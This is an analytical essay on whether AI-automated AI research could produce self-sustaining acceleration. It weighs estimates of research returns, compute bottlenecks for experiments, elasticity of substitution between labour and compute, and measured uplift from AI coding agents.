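Counting authors also treats them all as equally productive. If a growing field attracts less able or less experienced researchers, effective effort grows more slowly than the number of authors, so the estimate of r is too low. The count also leaves out computing power. If authors made faster progress partly because they could run more experiments each year, the estimate attributes all of that progress to their labour, so it is too high for labour alone.

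Researchers often have to use judgement to choose a measure of research effort, even when their later statistical analysis is sophisticated. Ideally, they would choose the measure that best explains the history of progress. Erdil and colleagues report that this is often impossible, because none of the available measures predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This result doesn't show that research effort is useless.

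### Which kind of efficiency

Most estimates for AI are based on training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one needs after training. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model that needs a quarter of the training compute has about half as many parameters, so it needs about half as much compute to run. A fourfold gain in training efficiency would then let a company run only about twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware.

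Forethought's August report uses this relationship to estimate what r would be without any gains in capability. It lowers the computer vision figure from 1.4 to about 1, then raises it to between 1 and 2 because there are other ways to reduce the compute needed to run a trained model, such as storing its parameters with fewer digits. Davidson and Houlden conclude that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even if AI researchers only become more numerous. This seems too strong, because the calculation omits the last three reductions in the table. Applying them in the same proportions would give an r of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. The case for an r above 1 on fixed hardware therefore depends largely on AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

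Other errors in measuring software quality work in the opposite direction. Most estimates count only pre-training, so they miss the gains from post-training and from better tools for AI agents, which makes r too low. But all the estimates for AI come from years when computing power grew quickly, and some of the gains depended on that growth, so r is too high for a company with fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues list these problems but don't try to say which is larger. Epoch AI also notes that the data for reinforcement learning measure how much practice a system needs, which doesn't determine the cost of training or running it.

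### The growth of AI companies

One way to avoid counting authors is to look at the companies that build the leading models. Cunningham and colleagues have collected recent estimates of how fast their research inputs are growing:

- The total staff of frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. This includes people who are not researchers.
- The total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months.
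- Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.
- OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they use to run AI agents that do research, or how quickly that amount is growing. Total research spending could provide a check, because research effort equals spending divided by the average price of researchers and computing power. If spending triples while that price falls by 20%, effort has grown 3.75-fold. But Cunningham and colleagues found estimates of research spending on computing power only for single years, and they found no suitable price index. An index made for other industries would not work well, because computing power gets cheaper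 quickly while salaries don't.

The available figures allow a crude calculation of r. Suppose staff grows 2.5-fold a year and has a weight of one third, while computing power grows 3.3-fold and has a weight of two thirds. Research effort then grows about threefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also grows threefold a year, r is 1, because the two growth rates are equal. The result depends little on staff growth, since r would be 1.07 if staff doubled each year and 0.95 if it tripled.

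The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more:

| Improvement in algorithmic efficiency per year | r if effort grows threefold a year |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training, frontier models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pre-training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (with some post-training) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all training) | 2.1 |

A tenfold improvement is 3.3 doublings and a threefold improvement is 1.6, so going from threefold to tenfold progress only about doubles r. That still moves r from the threshold to well above it. The threefold figure is probably too low for this calculation because it covers only pre-training, while the companies' staff and chips also work on post-training. But the evidence for tenfold progress is weak, so r for the companies' combined inputs could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 2. It could be higher if academic research contributes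 a lot. If total relevant effort only doubled each year, r would be 1.6 with threefold progress and 3.3 with tenfold progress.

The calculation also assumes balanced growth, which is doubtful for an industry that has expanded so quickly. The ratio understates r if the newest researchers and chips have not yet had their full effect, and overstates it if the companies have been using up easy improvements, as Stockfish's developers apparently did. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, call their joint paper's estimates of such parameters "very loose" and a first draft. They want AI companies to release more data.

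Also, an r of 1 or 2 here is the return to increasing staff and chips together. If only labour increased and kept its weight of one third, the return would be about 0.3 with threefold progress and 0.7 with tenfold progress, both below 1.

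## Whether limited computing power for experiments holds research back

Research staff and chips have grown together so far, but automation could make research staff grow much faster than chips. A company might run 100 times as many AI researchers within a year or two and still have about the same number of chips to test their ideas on.

Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calls limited computing power for experiments one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion through software alone. Machine learning researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. They can waste fewer experiments, but only up to a point. After that, progress on a fixed stock of chips slows because ideas keep getting harder to find and each discovery takes more experiments than the last.

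### Counting only labour's share

Ho and Whitfill showed in 2025 how much this could matter, using figures for OpenAI from the years after it released ChatGPT. Its spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year (3.7-fold) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). Algorithmic efficiency grew at 1.1, or threefold a year. They put computing power at about two thirds of research spending, within a range of 59% to 75%, and used the shares as weights:

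growth of research effort = ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

If research labour grows but computing power for experiments does not, the return is multiplied by labour's one-third share and falls to 0.32. The same adjustment would lower Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6, and would put all of their central estimates below 1.

The weights are only as accurate as the companies' judgement. If another million dollars of chips produced more progress than another million of salaries, a sensible company would move money into chips until an extra dollar spent on either produced the same progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when companies misjudge this, their spending shares still show what they believe about the value of each input. A company that buys chips ahead of need, or to serve customers later, would also appear to value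 experiments more than it does.

The calculation also assumes that labour's weight stays at one third no matter how much labour there is. Whether that holds depends on how well labour can replace experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists usually describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

R = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

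R is research effort, K is experimental compute and L is labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ (rho) expresses the elasticity of substitution, σ, on a scale where zero separates values of σ below 1 from values above 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the conditions under which software progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware, assuming AI can do everything human researchers do. The table restates its results in terms of r and β.

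| | σ | Effect of unlimited labour on fixed compute | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | above 1 | Effort grows without limit | r > 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas | exactly 1 | Effort grows without limit, but more slowly | r × labour's weight > 1 |
| Complements | below 1 | Effort reaches a ceiling | β < 0 |

The Cobb-Douglas case simplifies to R = K^γ × L^(1−γ). Ho and Whitfill assumed this form when they divided r by three. If compute and labor are complements, lasting acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then already produce an explosion.

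The ceiling follows from the formula. Suppose the weights are equal, ρ is −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83), and K and L both start at 1. As L grows while K stays at 1, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero and R approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. If λ is 1, an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make progress at most 32 times as fast as today. The next table shows how quickly research effort approaches such ceilings.

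| ρ | σ | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that within this range the bottleneck makes little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. That is roughly true if labour grows a hundredfold, but if it grows a thousandfold, research is only a third as fast at ρ = −0.2 as at ρ = 0.

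The ceiling also matters less than it seems, because a feedback loop can stop accelerating long before reaching it. Acceleration depends on how much another 1% of labour adds to research output. At ρ = −0.2, it adds 0.5% at the start, 0.28% once labour has grown 100-fold and 0.2% after 1,000-fold growth. To keep accelerating, the loop would need an r above 2 at first, then 3.5, then 5. Few estimates of r for software are that high. A company could still get a large one-time speed-up from its new AI researchers.

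### What companies bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of AI companies between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' time. If the relative price of compute halves and σ is 1, a company doubles its compute per researcher, and compute's share of the budget stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the company buys only 41% more compute per researcher, because extra chips are of little use without extra people, and compute's share falls. If σ is above 1, the company more than doubles its compute per researcher, and compute's share rises.

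Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They took staff numbers from PitchBook, which sells company data, and chip prices from rental rates. For pay, they used the financial accounts of OpenAI and DeepMind where available, and job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest. They had no record of research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

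With raw compute as the second input, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58. Each halving of the price of compute relative to labour was associated with about six times as much research compute per employee, so labour and compute appear to be good substitutes.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that an experiment at, say, 1% of the frontier scale became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that experiments are hard to replace. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers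 add nothing without extra experiments.

Both results are some distance from the dividing line of 1, even after allowing for errors in the data (the standard errors are 0.66 and 0.42), so the disagreement comes from the choice of input. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ. It changed σ a lot, which favours the version with near-frontier experiments. But that version relies on worse data. A constant ratio of research to training compute implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if that number did change.

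The assumption also puts the same number on both sides of the second regression, because they calculated research compute from training compute. The regression can therefore only estimate whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when people became relatively more expensive. The companies did not, but in an industry growing this fast, hiring also depends on how much money a company has just raised. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

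In the study, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper. That share should have fallen if labour and raw compute were strong complements, so the case for a bottleneck depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

### Experiments and final training runs

Other evidence shows that the ratio of one to three misdescribes how companies use their compute. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for "training" and $1 billion for "research", with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research spending in 2024. It then combined the two categories into $5 billion for research and development, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. Final training runs took only about a tenth of this total, so most of the "training" must have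 been something else, such as trial runs and generating synthetic data.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
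| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of money. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the actual calculations is probably higher.

The most precise figures come from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which recorded the chip time behind its Olmo 3 language models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that experiments, failed runs and other development took 6.85 million of 8.34 million chip-hours, or 82%. The share was about half in their earlier work, which focused on pre-training. They attribute the increase to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own trials. Development took 68.5% of the chip time in pre-training but more than 91% in every stage of post-training.

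Development thus rose from about one hour to 4.6 hours for each hour of final training. A change this large in the ratio could affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates, though a wrong but constant ratio would not have. If the ratio changed in the same way at the large companies, the number of frontier-scale experiments they could run was rising during years when the second regression treats it as constant.

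A large budget for experiments suggests that compute has a high weight, γ, at current prices, but it doesn't show how easily labour could replace experiments (σ). Companies might economise on experiments if labour became much cheaper. Denain and Wu looked for one sign of this in companies behind the frontier, which can copy what worked for others and so should need fewer experiments for each final run. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not.

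Running AI systems as researchers also takes chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. If the invented company moved 2,000 of its 4,000 experimental chips to running AI researchers, it would have far more ideas but could run only half as many experiments.

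In practice, the supply of computing power is growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. A company that triples its experiments every year can use many more researchers. But an acceleration that depends on this growth does not come from software alone.

### Evidence from other industries

Because nobody has measured σ well in AI research, sceptics have borrowed estimates from elsewhere. Epoch AI's researchers once cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. With equal weights on the two inputs, this limits AI progress to about six times its current pace. Davidson reports that other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives limits from about 2 to 100 times the current pace. For how well one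 research task can replace another, Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, taken from a model of AI and the whole economy. His own model leaves out experimental compute.

Forethought gives several reasons to distrust such borrowing. In the underlying data, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, whereas AI labour could grow by many orders of magnitude. The studies measure the number of workers, but not the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms gradually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Factories take years to do this, but Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research within days or weeks.

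These are good reasons not to use the manufacturing figure, but they don't establish a better one. Davidson's range for ρ comes mainly from a judgement about the ceiling. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up today's progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and no data yet contradict that position.

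### Better, cheaper and smaller experiments

Davidson also argues that researchers could get more out of the same chips. The simplest way is to choose experiments better. AI researchers could think longer about each design, stop failing runs early and remove waste from the code. The gain could be large, but it has a limit. If a company learns nothing from nine out of ten experiments, choosing perfectly would make its experiments ten times as productive, but the company couldn't repeat that gain once every experiment was useful. In the Jones model, choosing experiments better raises the pace, θ, but doesn't change whether the loop accelerates.

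Reducing the computing power each experiment needs could have a lasting effect. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many tests of the same kind. If this holds for all useful experiments, then both inputs to research, experiments and AI researchers, multiply as algorithms improve, even though the hardware is fixed, and the full r applies again.

The objection is that researchers are trying to improve the next model rather than last year's. The company also uses its better algorithms to train a more capable model on the same chips. If a useful test needs 1% of the compute of that model's training run, the company can run only the same number of tests, however good its algorithms become.

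Ho and Whitfill's figures depend heavily on how much of compute's weight belongs to experiments that need less compute as algorithms improve. The middle row assumes half. The last column uses the much less certain tenfold rate of algorithmic progress.

| Experiments that get cheaper | Return with threefold progress a year | Return with tenfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| Half, by weight | 0.64 | 1.3 |
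| None | 0.32 | 0.7 |

With threefold progress the loop fades in every row. With tenfold progress, the answer about experiments decides whether it accelerates.

Forethought replies that if a lack of near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against the extreme case where σ is close to zero and experiments are the scarce input. It is weaker evidence against milder versions, because the number of researchers grew in the same years and may have made up for part of the decline.

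Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, offers a different explanation for the steady progress. What a leading company now calls a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of top chips, far more than anyone had a few years ago. Experiments of this size could be large enough to reveal which ideas work at scale, but they would stop growing if the stock of hardware were fixed.

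Josephson's team also tested several past improvements on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The team credits the transformer, whose benefit depends on scale, with a 10- to 50-fold reduction in large models. The benefit of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, also depends on scale. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was hardly a problem, so its value became clear only later. Josephson concludes that the most valuable discoveries need a lot of compute to develop and confirm.

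That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Researchers can find an idea in small experiments even if it works best at large scale. Google's researchers trained the larger of the original transformers in three and a half days on eight chips, and Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's advantage grow with scale in even smaller experiments. Researchers therefore don't always need a frontier-sized run to notice that an improvement grows with scale, though they may need one to be sure.

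DeepSeek made progress despite a shortage of chips. Josephson reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes companies towards risky ideas that could save a lot of it. Large companies have less reason to take such risks because their failed runs cost more. But the improvements that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale. DeepSeek could also build on what richer companies had already found, which a lone leader with fixed hardware could not do.

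Davidson adds that AI can improve by several routes, and that a company needs only one that doesn't depend on large experiments. For instance, engineers could write better software around existing models, or have models generate training data for their successors. This is a fair criticism of the CES function, which treats all research as a single type. However, the routes that need little compute may also be the first to stop producing gains.

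Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite these bottlenecks at 10–40%, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year without new hardware. The arguments about smaller and more efficient experiments are good reason to reject a very low σ, but compute is still an obstacle because at least some ideas need to be confirmed at a scale that grows with the models. The return on fixed hardware is therefore probably higher than labour's share alone implies, but lower than the full r.

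### Waiting for training to finish

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point, because a model learns in steps and each step starts from the result of the previous one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final run for GPT-4.5 lasted 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 chips.

Reinforcement learning adds more waiting, because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them. The Olmo 3 reasoning models' attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, or pieces of words. Morrison and colleagues found that the chips that update the model were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for attempts to finish.

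If a run takes four months, a company can train at most three generations a year, one after another, however many researchers it has. To reach Davidson's 100,000-fold increase in a year, each generation would need about 46 times the effective compute of the last. With one-month runs, the company could train twelve generations, each needing only 2.6 times the effective compute of the one before. However, switching to shorter runs would first cut effective compute by a factor of four, because each run would perform only a quarter as many calculations on the same chips.

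Training time therefore limits how often the loop can repeat more than how far AI can improve in a year. Some improvements, such as making an existing model cheaper to run or giving it more post-training, avoid most of the wait because they don't require repeating its pre-training.

Experiments cause a similar delay. If each test takes ten days and the next idea depends on its result, a line of research can include at most 36 tests a year. Adding researchers allows more lines to run at once but cannot speed up any one of them. The Jones model represents this limit as a lower λ.

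### Experiments on research itself

The effects of labour and compute are hard to separate in company records because companies increased both at once. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and measuring how much each researcher improves an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of both labour and experimental compute. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

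The size of the change matters a great deal. The next table shows how much research effort rises when a team has more labour but the same compute, again with equal weights.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 32 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 12.4 |

If labour only doubles, the three cases differ by about 10%, which is too little to detect in something as uneven as research. Asking managers about doublings could therefore show how much each input matters today, but would show little about how well one can replace the other. With 32 times the labour, the cases are easy to tell apart. A company could not hire that many people for a trial, but it could run that many AI agents. It could also keep labour unchanged and give some teams 1/32 of their usual compute. Those teams' research effort would fall to 6%, 18% or 39% of its normal level, depending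 on the case.

If a team with 32 times the labour made progress about twelve times as fast, past values of r would be a reasonable guide to a feedback loop on fixed hardware. If it made progress five or six times as fast, each doubling of labour would help as much as the last, and forecasters should multiply r by labour's weight. If the team could never exceed twice its normal pace, that would show that computing power sets a hard limit. If adding compute without labour also hardly helped, labour would be a bottleneck too, and the first AI researchers might contribute more than later ones.

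These trials would not show whether experiments have to grow with the frontier. To find out, Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs work in large ones. If the best method at small scale usually remains the best at large scale, companies can keep testing with little computing power as their models improve. If the ranking often changes, they need experiments near frontier scale, and better algorithms will not relieve the shortage of computing power. The test's final comparison requires a frontier-sized run, which only a few companies can afford.

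A short trial could also bias the result. A team that suddenly receives 32 times its usual labour will not know how to use it at first, so a trial of a few weeks would make labour and compute look less substitutable than they are. Companies could check for this by keeping the same budgets for several months and measuring whether the teams with extra labour pull further ahead.

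## How much research a more capable AI adds

AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI adds enough research effort. The size of the second effect is the least known, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the hardest to measure. Historical data don't show it, because people did almost all AI research until coding agents became useful around 2025.

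### More AI workers or better ones

An AI company can get more research labour by running more copies of a model or by switching to a better model. In Whitfill's account, the computing power available for running models determines how many AI workers a company has, and the computing power used to train them determines how good each one is.

Past estimates of r are based mostly on changes in the number of researchers. If a field grows from 1,000 to 2,000 people of similar ability, we can observe how much faster it advances. But no field has ever replaced all its researchers with much more capable ones, so we have no similar data on the effect of ability. The Jones model avoids this problem by treating a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford,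 who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Cunningham and colleagues still use an exchange rate of this kind. Existing estimates imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these estimates are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks and models. Total research effort rises by less than AI labour does. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, one more ECI point adds only about 1.5% to 3% to its research effort.

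### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, with algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripling each year. They find that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or about seven points for each tripling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

Tripling algorithmic efficiency then adds about seven points. At an r of 1, keeping up the same pace after a tripling takes three times the research effort, so those seven points have to triple it. This comes to about 15% per point:

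1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate what a point has been worth in practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, this is

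ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is therefore about 0.56, so the loop fades.

### How far to trust the 9%

The table changes one assumption at a time. The loop accelerates if the last column is above 1.

| Assumption | Extra research effort per ECI point | Threshold | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| Uplift is twofold | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
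| The fourfold uplift applies only to labour, which has a weight of one third | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |
| Better algorithms raise the ECI half as much as extra compute does | 9% | 31% | 0.28 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, so r is 2.1 | 9% | 7% | 1.2 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since staff were estimating their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers found a 1.4-fold to twofold increase. The estimate depends much less on the starting point. METR (2026) reports that its earlier study, with data from February to June 2025, found AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. If the same was true at Anthropic, the estimate would rise only from 9% to about 10%.

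A bigger problem is that uplift on a person's tasks is larger than the resulting increase in total research effort. An engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments. If labour has a weight of one third, quadrupling it raises research effort by only about 59%. Some of the uplift may also come from running more AI rather than from using a more capable model, as companies now devote far more computing power to coding agents.

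Averaging over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose uplift rose from nothing to 1.5-fold over the first ten points, then to fourfold over the last six. Each of the last six would have added about 16%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response has been rising, and note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them, writing for METR, say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

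The loop was probably still below the threshold in mid-2026, because the last row of the table requires both very fast algorithmic progress and a fourfold uplift to research as a whole. But given these uncertainties, the gap between 9% and 15% is too small for us to predict how long the loop will stay below the threshold.

Comparing the results of people who use different models would give a more direct estimate than asking them about their productivity. METR piloted this approach in November 2026, in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. With enough participants, one could divide the difference in results by the difference in the models' ECI scores to estimate how much each ECI point adds, at least for that kind of task.

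### Cheaper AI labour and fewer human-only tasks

A single number per ECI point doesn't explain why better AI helps. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) names three things that determine how much AI helps research: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. Tadepalli's model is similar. It has two channels, which he calls efficiency (how much work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do) and capability (the share of tasks it can do at all), and each has its own threshold for lasting acceleration.

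Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

AI output per chip = constant × A^η

share of tasks only humans can do = A^(−μ)

If A rises by 1%, each chip does η% (eta) more work and the human-only share shrinks by μ% (mu). With λ, β and σ as before, self-sustaining acceleration requires both

efficiency return = λη ÷ β > 1

and

capability return = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ) × β) > 1

In words, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the AI labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies and the ceiling that human-only tasks put on research output. The factor 1 − σ appears because the ceiling rises faster than the human-only share falls. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, halving that share raises the ceiling almost sixfold.

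The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. The invented company has 100 people and AI agents that do the work of another 100. If the agents learned to do every task but became no cheaper to run, the company would still have only 200 workers' worth of labour.

To estimate the efficiency return, Tadepalli combines four measures of how fast AI is getting cheaper at a fixed level of performance. He gets a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold, and divides it by the growth of research staff, 0.86 a year:

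0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so he uses METR's time horizon to estimate the capability return. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From 96 tasks that METR timed people on, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The resulting capability return is about 3.5.

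Both central estimates are above 1 but uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. The efficiency return exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws, the capability return did in 85%, and both did in 49%. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker channel in 80% of the draws, so he concludes that better data on efficiency would be the most useful.

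That conclusion depends on Tadepalli's measure of research effort, which counts only staff. If total effort, including computing power, grew threefold a year, the efficiency return would be 0.84 and the loop would fade.

The capability estimate also assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Deciding which experiment to run next may take a researcher ten minutes but draw on years of experience. If only length mattered, AI should have taken over such decisions long ago. The estimate also implies that the share of tasks only humans can do falls by more than 99% in two years if computing power keeps growing as it has. This might be true of programming, but it's hard to believe of research as a whole.

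Research judgement is the usual example of work that resists automation. It includes choosing a problem, recognising a dead end and guessing whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. Such decisions are hard to practise because their results often take months to appear. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems. Judgement is also improving. In an Anthropic study they cite, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Tadepalli's model cannot fully represent what happens if this continues, because it counts better-than-human judgement only as cheaper labour.

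### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while AI agents pick faster but can only reach the low ones. If q is the share within the agents' reach, then

apples left = q × e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − q) × e^(−hx)

Here x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and h and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Only the first term contains y, so if q is 40%, even unlimited spending on agents leaves 60% of the apples on the tree.

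One agent may be worth a week of a researcher's time, but two agents may be worth less than two weeks because both look for the same easy improvements. A company does best to spend on agents until another dollar would achieve as much if spent on people, and then to spend on people. Each new generation of models can find slightly harder improvements, which gives progress a one-time boost. In the Jones model, by contrast, more AI labour raises the rate of progress for as long as that labour is available.

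Cunningham and Shetty show that their model can agree with the Jones model when people do all the work, but that once agents join in, each further 1% of agent labour adds less than the last. Predicting what agents will find next also requires knowing how many of the remaining discoveries are easy, as well as the total number of discoveries. This is a problem for any forecast that applies an r measured on people to AI agents.

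Agents could still start a self-sustaining acceleration if the improvements they find make the next generation more capable, and if each gain in capability puts enough new improvements within reach to produce a larger gain in the next generation. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities, which nobody knows. The model also leaves out the cost of running agents, which Tadepalli's efficiency channel covers.

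The evidence in the paper consists mostly of examples. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. It kept about 20, which together reduced training time by about 11%. These were real improvements he had missed, but he did not consider them novel research. In AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up programs, an agent achieved one of the largest gains, 142-fold, by replacing slow Python code with calls to a standard library. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, very loosely, that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by as much as a professional could in a week to a month.

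Shallow ideas can still add up to a lot. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight chips. In April 2026, METR classified all 77 records and found that shallow and moderately deep ideas accounted for a 21-fold speed-up out of 31-fold in total. AI agents were credited in four of the records, none of which relied on a deep idea. But METR points out that recent human records looked much the same, so four cases cannot show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. One of the agents also found a setting that had had no effect for months without anyone noticing.

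### What $10,000 of agent work achieves

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun for a more careful test. It measured the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors said that six of their records, which together cut training time by 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours. From this and a language model's estimates of the effort behind other records, METR estimated that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. All human work since 2024 came to about $250,000. The cost of a 1% gain did not rise even as training time halved, which would mean a β near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

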